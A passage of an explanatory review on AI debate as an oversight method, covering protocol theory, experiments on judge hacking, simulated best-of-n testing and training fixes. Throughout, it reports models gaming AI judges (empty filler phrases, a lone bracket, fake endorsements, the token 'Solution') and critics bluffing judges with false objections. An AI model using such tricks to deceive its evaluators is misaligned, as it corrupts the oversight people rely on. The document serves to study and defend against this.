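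In the main example, a proposer defends a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer claims that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false claim.

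The same calculation works for any number of papers. If the proposer labels two-thirds of the sub-claims as true but at most half are, then at least one-sixth of all sub-claims are falsely labelled as true. The chance that a random pick from the sub-claims labelled true is false is therefore at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

More fragile arguments are much harder to check:

| Argument about 99 papers | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds an error |
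|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and the proposer claims 66 | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| A majority is enough, and the proposer claims 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 must support the assumption | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

With a limit of ρ = 4, the proposer in the second and third rows would lose before anyone checked a paper, even if all its claims were true. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions that rely on fuzzy human judgment, where a conclusion shouldn't depend on a single uncertain answer.

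To handle other ways of combining sub-claims, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all sub-claims is the sensitivity, ρ, which mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. The critic picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the proposer's actual errors form one of these sets, so the chance of picking an error is at least 1/ρ. In the first row of the table, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

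Once the critic has picked a false sub-claim, the proposer has to defend it with further sub-claims, and some of those must be false too. Over d rounds, the chance of following a false claim all the way to the judge is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. Running about 290 debates would give a 99% chance of catching the false claim at least once, whereas a full check with 99 sub-claims at each step would require about 970,000 judgments. The advantage shrinks quickly as arguments become more fragile, because raising ρ from 4 to 50 raises ρ^d from 64 to 125,000.

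Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the small questions are all different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − η needs at least (1 − 2η)ρ^d answers from the judge. In the three-round example, 99% reliability requires at least 63 answers. The bound applies even if the checker can see the entire argument, but it assumes that the judge is a black box. A better protocol would therefore have to use some knowledge of how the judge reaches its answers. Measurements of the judge's biases might provide this knowledge, but Li and colleagues leave open what form it could take.

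In prover-estimator debate, the critic's winning strategy depends on what the proposer does, and the guarantee holds only on average across questions. In the newer protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question. The critic also doesn't have to persuade anyone or know which sub-claims are false. This prevents critics from bluffing a weakened judge with false accusations, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But the proposer still chooses and words the claims that reach the judge.

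### The judge's answers still define the truth

In both prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol, a claim at the lowest level counts as true if the judge says it is, so a proposer wins by repeating the judge's mistake and loses by contradicting it. In prover-estimator debate, the critic also does best in the last round by predicting the judge's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

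Even random errors would complicate the three-round example. If the judge had an independent 2% chance of getting each small question wrong, a true claim would lose 2% of debates and a false one at least 3.5%. Developers could detect this difference over many debates, but they couldn't reject a claim after a single loss, because a true claim would have about a 99.7% chance of losing at least once in 290 debates.

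Biased errors are worse than random ones. If the proposer can defend a false claim using only questions that the judge reliably gets wrong in the proposer's favour, it will never lose the debate, however many times the developers run it.

Stable arguments don't solve this problem, because stability limits the effect of errors only when each sub-claim is unlikely to be wrong. If all 66 papers in the example used the same faulty method and the judge didn't recognise the fault, the judge would accept all 66.

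Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that robust arguments can sometimes make the critic unnecessary. If a conclusion would stay the same after changes to a fraction ε of the judge's answers, the judge can verify a single model's work by checking a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. They count only the questions used in the computation, so irrelevant questions can't inflate this fraction as they do in Dai's example. To make a computation more robust, they suggest rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, but neither method corrects a mistake that people make however the question is worded.

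Irving had planned to see whether the overwriting rule could work in recursive debates between limited debaters. Neither of the two newer protocols includes it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope later work will address.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee safety either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to influence what else the judge learns, without changing the verdict.

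### An attempt to train prover-estimator debaters

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether it does, using small Llama models and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In the main experiment, the proposer and critic each had 1 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

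After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the judge's answers. They updated the proposer by reinforcement learning once every five batches, rewarding it for exposing the critic's errors and for reaching correct answers. Neither model clearly improved, and each of the theory's main assumptions broke down:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
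|---|---|
| The critic's probabilities are accurate | Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors fluctuated throughout training |
| Sub-claims support the claim above them | They drifted away from it, sometimes to unrelated points |
| Each debater learns a good response to the other | The proposer hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative |
| The judge is reliable on the smallest claims | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

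These failures probably reinforced one another. Incoherent sub-claims are hard to judge, unreliable judgments make it harder for the critic to learn accurate probabilities, and a poor critic gives the proposer little useful feedback. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the critic gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

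Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through gradient-based training, and call the failure structural rather than a result of the models' size. The experiment doesn't establish this. The main run lasted at most 100 batches, so the proposer received only about 20 updates, which could explain why it hardly changed. Models this small may also have been unable to write coherent sub-claims or estimate their probabilities, whatever the incentives.

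The debates were also short, and none contained deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou agree that their results don't refute the theory. They recommend first making sure the judge is consistent on small claims, then training the critic alone until its estimates are accurate, and then training both debaters together.

Li and colleagues' protocol might avoid some of these difficulties. An honest critic only has to calculate the sensitivity and pick a sub-claim at random. An ordinary program could do both, so developers might need to train only the proposer. The proposer would still have to learn to write coherent sub-claims, and Li and colleagues report no training experiments.

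## How can a protocol be tested before it is used for training?

A full training run is the most direct test of a debate protocol, but it is expensive, and a failed run can produce a model that has learned to mislead its judge. Cheaper tests can rule out some bad protocols first. The most developed one, by Gould and colleagues, imitates training by generating many versions of each speech and selecting the ones that sway the judge.

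### Why accuracy on ordinary debates is a poor guide

A judge that is accurate on ordinary debates can still make rare errors that become common during training, so a useful test has to predict which errors the debaters will find.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's errors a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven AI judges, with no critic. The judges could see the correct answers, but some still accepted nonsense such as a lone opening bracket. For each trick, the researchers estimated how many rewards it would earn at the start of training:

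rewards per step = responses per step × share using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and works 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step on average. A trick that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses is rewarded less than once.

In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it started with the trick that scored highest on this measure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. Ordinary accuracy could be misleading too. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

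The tricks were too rare to matter until Lyu and colleagues added them to the model's earlier training data, so the study doesn't show how often they would come to dominate in normal training. The calculation also requires a list of known tricks, and an optimiser may find others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that found, without any hint, that its judge favoured certain keywords.

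Developers should test a protocol on problems as hard as those they will train on, because easier problems can hide a weakness. In the main runs, the model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Few honest attempts succeed on these, so a trick that the judge accepts stands out more from the other responses.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that judges with a better general ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training usually held up better during it. But two judges of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, started with nearly the same ability (0.84 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). By late in training, the rate of rejecting wrong answers had fallen by 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

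An overall score can also hide a judge's difficulty in choosing between answers to the same question, the comparison that drives training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47, but choosing its favourite of four answers achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. GPT-5 was better at recognising which prompts had good answers overall than at comparing answers to the same prompt, and it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores about two-thirds of the time.

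A method can look better in a test without optimisation and still do worse in training. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% on the same pairs without direct comparison. But when Kenton and colleagues trained on direct comparisons in mathematics, without a critic, the proposer learned to hack the judge faster.

### Simulating training by selecting the best of n

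Gould and colleagues, working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, add optimisation to the test without changing the model's weights. For each question, they build a tree of possible debates:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. In the longer format, the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. A weaker model judges every branch by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the total for both words.

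They then simulate a debater that has learned to win by drawing n of its options at random and keeping the one with the best score. A larger n represents stronger optimisation. The draws are with replacement, so the same option can come up twice. If N options have ranks from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of selecting the option with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. With N = 4 and n = 2, the chances for the solutions from worst to best are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With N = 50 and n = 20, the top solution has about a 33% chance. Because the formula gives these chances directly, the researchers can vary n without generating more text.

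The critic wants the judge to give the proposer a low score, so its ranking is reversed. The calculation starts with the last speech and works backwards. In a debate without a rebuttal, it first finds each solution's average score after the critic has selected the best of m critiques. It then selects the best of n solutions using those averages. With unlimited selection on both sides, the proposer chooses the solution that survives its most damaging critique:

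max over a of [min over c of J(a, c)]

Here J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c. A rebuttal adds another maximum inside the minimum, because the proposer replies after seeing the critique.

In this invented example, the proposer has four solutions and the critic has two critiques of each. Best-of-two selection picks the more damaging critique with probability 3/4.

| Solution | Correct? | Score without a critique | Scores after the two critiques | Average over both critiques | Average with best-of-two critic |
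|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | No | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A solution picked at random is correct half the time and has an average score of 0.68. If the proposer selects the best of two without a critic, the average score rises to 0.76 but accuracy falls to 37.5%, because A ranks first. With an unoptimised critic, B ranks first and A second, and accuracy rises to 62.5%. Optimising the critic lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 62.5%. In this simulation, a stronger critic improves the proposals only if it changes which solutions rank highest.

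### What Gould and colleagues found

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. They used 28 questions that Sonnet solved in roughly 5% to 60% of attempts. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 contains puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and miniF2F-LEAN contains problems that require proofs the Lean program can check.

| Task | Optimising the proposer against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
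|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose and accuracy fell | Win rate fell and accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Optimising the critic made almost no difference | Accuracy rose |
| miniF2F-LEAN | Signs of judge hacking | Win rate fell and accuracy rose | Accuracy fell and win rate rose |

Extra text alone might have produced these gains. To check, Gould and colleagues gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on miniF2F-LEAN. The general pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

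Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the tasks. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because stronger selection uses fewer of the sampled critiques, which makes the estimates noisier. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, apparently by favouring critiques with a numerical counterexample, but it hurt on another because even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample.

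One published example suggests that this selection can reward a critique that contains an error. The proposer gave a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk that starts at the centre of a tree and must visit every point. For a centre joined to two points, the formula gives 6 steps. One critique also calculated 6, found no error, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The strongest critique calculated 4 and cut that chance to zero. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step out, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other point. The winning critique was right that the formula fails, but its own arithmetic was wrong. The simulation still counts this as a success because the judge rejected a wrong solution.

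The unoptimised critic may also look better in the simulation than it would in training. Each solution's score is an average over 50 critiques, while a training step may use only one. In a follow-up analysis in the comments on Gould and colleagues' post, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critiques added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Much of the critic's benefit may therefore come from averaging, which reduces noise in the judge's scores.

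### What the simulation can miss

Selecting among a model's answers can expose the same failure as training the model. Zhou had a small model write 16 answers to each programming problem and keep the one it judged best. Compared with picking one at random, this widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points. The true pass rate hardly changed, at 27% and 29%.

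But selecting the best answer to one question can't show what a model would learn across thousands. A trick that helps a little on every question may never produce the best answer to any one, yet training can make it a habit, as it did with the fake endorsements in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of general judge hacking. They consider success in the simulation necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

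The simulation may also miss the critic's most damaging strategy. If a critic attacks every solution and pushes all the scores down to between 0.01 and 0.03, best-of-n selection still works as long as the better solutions rank higher. But in training, a judge that casts a few yes-or-no votes would probably reject every solution, leaving the proposer with nothing to learn from. Developers should therefore check how low the scores fall as well as how accurate the selected solutions are.

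The judge in the main simulation gave its verdict in a single word, without reasoning first. Letting it reason on LiveCodeBench, with eight votes per debate, improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. The debaters couldn't reason privately because of the cost. Critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust them. Gould and colleagues didn't test whether other debater prompts would change the results.

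The experiment covered so few questions because of the cost. With rebuttals, each question required about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost about $500, plus about $3 for judging. The full tree for 28 questions would cost about $14,000. Another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise the cost per question to roughly $10,000.

The simulation also assumes that each side can find its best available speeches. A protocol that does well in the simulation may still fail if the debaters can't learn to play it well, as happened in Guan and Hou's experiment.

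### A sequence of tests

Developers could combine this simulation with methods from earlier studies, starting with the cheapest so that they can reject a bad protocol early.

| Test | Warning sign | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Paired debates, with a bias added to one side | Verdicts shift toward the biased side | Tactics that nobody thought to include |
| Comparison of critic and judge as classifiers | The critic is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers | How the critic behaves once winning is rewarded |
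| Best-of-n selection, checked against hidden answers | Win rate rises while accuracy falls | Habits that spread across questions |
| Short training runs, with hidden answers and matches between versions | Debaters win more, but accuracy or verdicts get worse | Problems that appear only in longer training |

For the paired debates, developers can add the same tactic to the true side and the false side in turn, as Liu and colleagues did. They should also let the opponent reply to it, which that study did not do. Judge accuracy alone is a poor measure, since it can rise simply because debaters give the judge more information. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures how much more reward a debater gets by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If adding a tactic to the false side makes arguing for the false answer more rewarding than arguing for the true one,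 the protocol needs to change before training.

The classifier comparison uses Elasky and colleagues' measure of the gap between critic and judge. Developers should add deliberately false critiques to test whether the judge checks them.

Best-of-n selection comes next because it requires many more model calls. Developers should increase the selection pressure on each side separately to see which one is exploiting the judge. They can then use the hidden answers to check whether the selected solutions are more often correct.

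A short training run can reveal habits that selection misses. The debaters' win rates against each other may stay level while both are changing, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version against slightly earlier and later opponents. If a later critic beats an earlier proposer more often, it has learned either to find errors or to bluff, and hidden answers help to tell which.

One short run isn't enough, because judge hacking can appear in some runs and not in others, as it did when Zhou trained a Gemma model. If it appears in 60% of runs, there is a 40% chance that it won't appear in a single run, and about a 6% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs.

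Throughout these tests, developers should keep the judge's raw responses and record any verdicts the software couldn't read, as Yang and colleagues recommend. They also need new problems for the final check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a judge tuned on ten cases fit those cases rather than human judgement in general. The same could happen to debate rules that developers keep adjusting on one small set of problems.

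### Tasks without known answers

Much of this sequence doesn't work on open-ended tasks, such as judging a research plan. Developers can still run paired debates to see whether jargon or an angry tone changes the verdict, since neither should matter. But they can't tell whether these tactics help bad plans more than good ones. Best-of-n selection can show that the judge prefers the selected plans, but not that they are better, and matches between versions can show only which debater is more convincing.

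Developers could plant errors in work that experts have already checked. They would then know what the critic should find, and could use the original work to test whether the critic makes false accusations. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, and the checked work may contain mistakes that the experts missed.

Planted errors also can't show whether a proposer is avoiding criticism by making vaguer claims. Experts could test for that by comparing plans from early and late in a short training run, without knowing which is which, and choosing the one they would rather carry out. If they increasingly prefer the early plans while the judge prefers the late ones, training is probably rewarding the wrong qualities. If the experts and the judge agree, they may still share a bias.

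## How could debaters be trained to withstand biased judges?

When a test shows that a protocol fails, developers can change the rules of the debate, but they can also change how they turn verdicts into rewards, which judge gives each verdict, and whether the judge and critic learn during training. They could also add a model that warns the judge about manipulation. Most of the evidence on these training choices comes from training without debate.

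| Choice | Evidence from training debaters | Evidence from other training |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Stopped critics from dominating | Shortened answers without lowering scores |
| Penalty for false critiques | None found | Worked when an outside tool checked each critique |
| Credit for conceding | Allowing draws didn't help in preliminary runs | None found |
| Some known answers | Taught a critic to recognise errors while the proposer stayed fixed | 1% to 10% prevented a collapse in accuracy |
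| Varied judges | None found | Averaging several judges didn't stop judge hacking |
| Critic that learns | Did better than a fixed critic in preliminary runs | Did better than a fixed critic |
| Agent that flags manipulation | None found | None found |

### Rewarding the critic for being right

A critic with a reward of 1 − r gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, and Kenton and colleagues found that instructions to confirm correct answers didn't stop it from attacking them. Wells and colleagues suggested, but had not tested, a large penalty whenever the proposer can show that a critique is false. Suppose a false critique of a correct answer wins 20% of the time, conceding earns nothing, and the penalty is 0.5. Conceding then earns more on average than a false critique if developers catch more than 40% of false critiques (0.2 / 0.5). If a weaker judge believes 60% of false critiques,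 the penalty has to exceed 1.5 at a 40% detection rate.

The harder problem is deciding which critiques are false. If the same judge decides, the proposer can learn to make true critiques look false, and honest critics will then receive the penalty. A program can check quotations and arithmetic, but not most other claims.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward with an outside check. One model wrote short biographies, and a critic picked a fact to challenge. A tool then checked that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic received a reward of 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the writer received 1 and the critic 0, so the critic gained nothing by challenging a correct fact. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of its facts were correct after training with the critic, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every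 fact. Training with the critic required about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the tool's results with random ones in a smaller model's training, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.7%. The reward is only as reliable as the tool's results, and debate is meant for tasks where no such tool exists.

Credit for conceding has a different weakness, because a stubborn judge could lead the critic to concede wrong answers. If the critic earns 0.3 for agreeing with an answer that the judge then accepts, it will score higher on average by conceding whenever its chance of winning an attack is below 30%. Both sides would also score higher by agreeing on whatever the judge likes. In the closest test on debaters, Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with draws did no better than training without a critic.

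Developers could avoid this by rewarding the critic for agreeing with the truth on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues trained critics this way only with a fixed proposer, so their results don't show whether a critic would stay truthful if it were also rewarded in ordinary debates.

Length penalties are easier to apply because a program can count words, whereas no simple count can measure false confidence or a misleading choice of facts. Kenton and colleagues used length penalties on debaters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested one outside debate, in a 2026 paper on training with rubrics that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the bias study described earlier. They trained a small model to answer medical questions, and with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 43% of the trained model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit. A length penalty cut this to 0.2%, and the score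 rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

### How many known answers are enough?

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* that a few known answers can stabilise training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without a critic. A copy of the model, updated along with it, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability.

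Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers showed the evaluator the true answer on 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when they showed it on 1%.

That 1% may be enough only when problems are easy and the reward is logarithmic. Suppose an honest solution gets a probability of 0.95 and an empty template gets 0.99. The template gains only ln(0.99 / 0.95), or about 0.04. When the evaluator sees the true answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 0.0001, the template loses about 9.2. If this happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is about 0.09, which outweighs the gain. But if honest attempts get 0.3 and the template gets 0.9, the gain is 1.1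 and 1% is far too little.

Rewards in debate training usually range from 0 to 1, so a debater can lose at most one point per problem by using a trick. If a trick gains 0.2 points on ordinary problems and loses a full point on problems with known answers, it lowers the debater's average reward only when more than a sixth of the problems (0.2 / 1.2) have known answers.

The choice of training problems matters as well as their number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. One strict AI judge tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about such capitals, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. When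 tested on questions outside the training set, the trained model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before training.

Yue and Vance then changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, using a copy of the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting. The model refused 90% of the questions about former-state capitals when all twelve verdicts were rejections and 5% when all were acceptances. Correct verdicts on 1.6% of the training questions therefore removed most of the damage, because those were the kind of question on which the judge was biased.

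Correct verdicts on individual answers transferred much less. Training with the full answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. If debate training behaves similarly, training on known answers in mathematics may do little to correct a bias that affects research plans. Debaters could learn to argue carefully about mathematics and manipulatively about everything else. Overall accuracy might not reveal this. In Yue and Vance's experiment, accuracy and the overall rate of refusals looked normal even when the model had stopped answering most questions in one category.

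### Drawing each verdict from a pool of judges

A panel combines several verdicts on one debate. Developers could instead pick a judge at random for each debate, which takes no more compute than using the same judge every time. The debaters wouldn't know which model or prompt they would face, so they would have to learn arguments that work on average across judges.

Suppose a trick gains 0.2 with one judge in four and loses 0.1 with the other three. Its expected value is

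¼ × 0.2 − ¾ × 0.1 = −0.025

so training discards it. The result depends on how the other judges react.

| Judges that reward the trick | Effect with each of the others | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| One of four | 0 | +0.05 |
| Two of four | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| All four | No others | +0.2 |

If a trick sways some judges in the pool and the others ignore it, using it still raises a debater's average score, so the pool only slows debaters in learning it. To be useful, the pool needs judges that penalize the trick.

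Hard problems weaken this protection because many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem. Suppose one of eight attempts uses the trick and the other seven are honest but wrong. The judge that falls for the trick accepts only that attempt, which then scores far above the group's average. The other three judges reject all eight, so the attempts tie and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore reinforces the trick a quarter of the time and never discourages it. Lyu and colleagues calculated that, after the usual scaling, a successful trick counted about 2.6 times as much on their hard problems as on their easy ones.

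Developers should also use the same judge for every attempt at a problem. If each attempt had a different judge, some would score better only because their judge was more lenient.

Like a panel, a pool also needs members that make different errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a pool is worth when its scores are averaged:

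effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. Drawing one judge at random gives the same average reward as averaging them all, so it is just as vulnerable to errors the judges share.

Real judges share many errors. When Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers, 76% to 88% of the correct answers that any one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. Training with a majority vote of five judges still led the models to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that an opening word such as "Solution" can win approval from judges in several model families, even when they have the correct answer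 for comparison.

Other experiments have trained single models against several judges at once. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four evaluators from different model families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before, because the model found empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues had more success when they averaged two judges' scores but ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. This gave a medical score of 0.347, compared with 0.307 when they averaged the judges on every answer, and 0.296 and 0.338 when they trained with each judge alone. On a science test, their best result was only 0.6 points above training with the best single judge, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 100.

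Ignoring disagreements can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal such a bias, because they look the same whether every judge overrates an answer or the answer is better. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a judgment made in a different way.

Developers can also vary what the judge looks for. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored answers against lists of criteria and ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They tracked the answers' quality with a stronger judge. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full list, 18.0 points when it ignored 30% of the criteria, and 16.4 points when it ignored 50%. Changing the criteria therefore slowed judge hacking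 but didn't stop it. The method was less effective when criteria were near-duplicates, because one could keep rewarding a habit while the other was absent, and a pool of similar judges would have the same problem.

Adding deliberate biases to the pool may not remove a bias that all the judges share. Suppose all four judges favour long speeches by 0.05. If developers instruct two of them to favour long speeches by a further 0.3 and the other two to favour short ones by 0.3, the added biases cancel out and the average preference for long speeches is still 0.05. To remove it, developers would need to add more bias towards short speeches than towards long ones, so they would have to know what the original bias was and roughly how strong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that added known biases to a judge,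 but to study judge hacking rather than prevent it.

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters against a varied pool of judges. A first test could repeat Kenton and colleagues' experiment with several judges and then evaluate the debaters with a judge from outside the pool.

### Critics that learn

If the critic doesn't change during training, the proposer can learn what satisfies it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the proposer learned to satisfy an untrained critic by writing less.

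| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| With an untrained critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| With a critic that also learned | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the untrained critic, a slightly higher share of the facts in the model's biographies were correct, but the biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training. With a critic that learned, they contained more correct facts than before training.

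On programming problems, the share of the untrained critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that fixed critics didn't help debaters. But Wu and colleagues' critic could earn rewards only for real errors, whereas a debate critic can also learn to exploit the judge.

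Another option is to check the critic's reasoning separately from its conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) does this for mathematical proofs. A model that grades proofs can reject a wrong proof for an invented reason and still earn full reward for the right grade, so the paper trains a second model to check whether the faults named by the grader are real, and makes that check part of the grader's reward. In debate, the same method could withhold reward from a critic that defeats a wrong answer with a false objection. The second model would need its own training data, which in the paper relied on experts to grade proofs and critiques. Research plans would require similar expert work, and the checker could have biases too.

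### Judges that learn

Developers can also retrain the judge as debaters discover its weaknesses. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues alternately trained a small judge and a larger model that tried to convince it. The larger model argued for correct solutions to school mathematics problems in some runs and for wrong ones in others. The judge became harder to fool over successive rounds, but its training used known correct answers.

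Retraining the judge may achieve little without an outside source of correction. Rentschler and Roberts' evaluator shared the model's weights and so changed throughout training, but the model still learned to fool it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current model's attempts at web tasks. This keeps exposing the reward model to new behaviour, but the survey lists judge robustness under long training as an open problem.

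Fixing one weakness in the judge can also lead the model to exploit another. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one trick that the judge would have accepted, and each time the model switched to a different one. They had planted several tricks in the model beforehand, so it already had others to use. Their study suggests that developers should look for the next most likely trick before retraining the judge.

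Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating the judge, because the critic improves along with the proposer. Liu and colleagues, whose models learned to fool judges that reasoned before scoring, recommend training judges on adversarial examples and updating their instructions. The two approaches are compatible, but there is little evidence on how they work together.

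Retraining a judge risks moving it away from human judgment. If an update makes the judge give less weight to harsh critiques, it may start ignoring harsh critiques that are correct. If another model labels the new debates used for retraining, the judge picks up that model's biases. If people label them, the debaters may already have learned to manipulate those people.

A retrained judge may also fit only the examples used to update it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the overfitted judge exactly matched human labels on 80% of the tuning cases but 51.9% of the full set.

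Comparing each judge only with the previous version can hide gradual drift. If each update changes a different 5% of verdicts from right to wrong, every new judge agrees with the last one 95% of the time, but after ten updates half the verdicts have become wrong. Developers should test every version against a fixed set of human verdicts that they never use for training. They also need new human verdicts on recent debates, because the fixed set won't contain the debaters' latest tactics.

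### An agent that flags manipulation

Another proposal adds a third agent that would score how likely each claim is to exploit human biases, based on features such as misleading framing or absolute language. If the score passed a threshold, the system would either hide the claim from the judge or show it with a warning and ask the judge to reconsider. To test the agent, one debater would train on data about human biases and then try to exploit those biases.

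The proposal measures how well people distinguish true claims from false ones with a statistic from psychology:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 1.1. If manipulation leads the judge to accept 70% of false claims, d′ falls to about 0.3. A judge who becomes more willing to accept every claim can keep the same d′, so a fall in d′ indicates that the judge has become worse at telling true claims from false ones.

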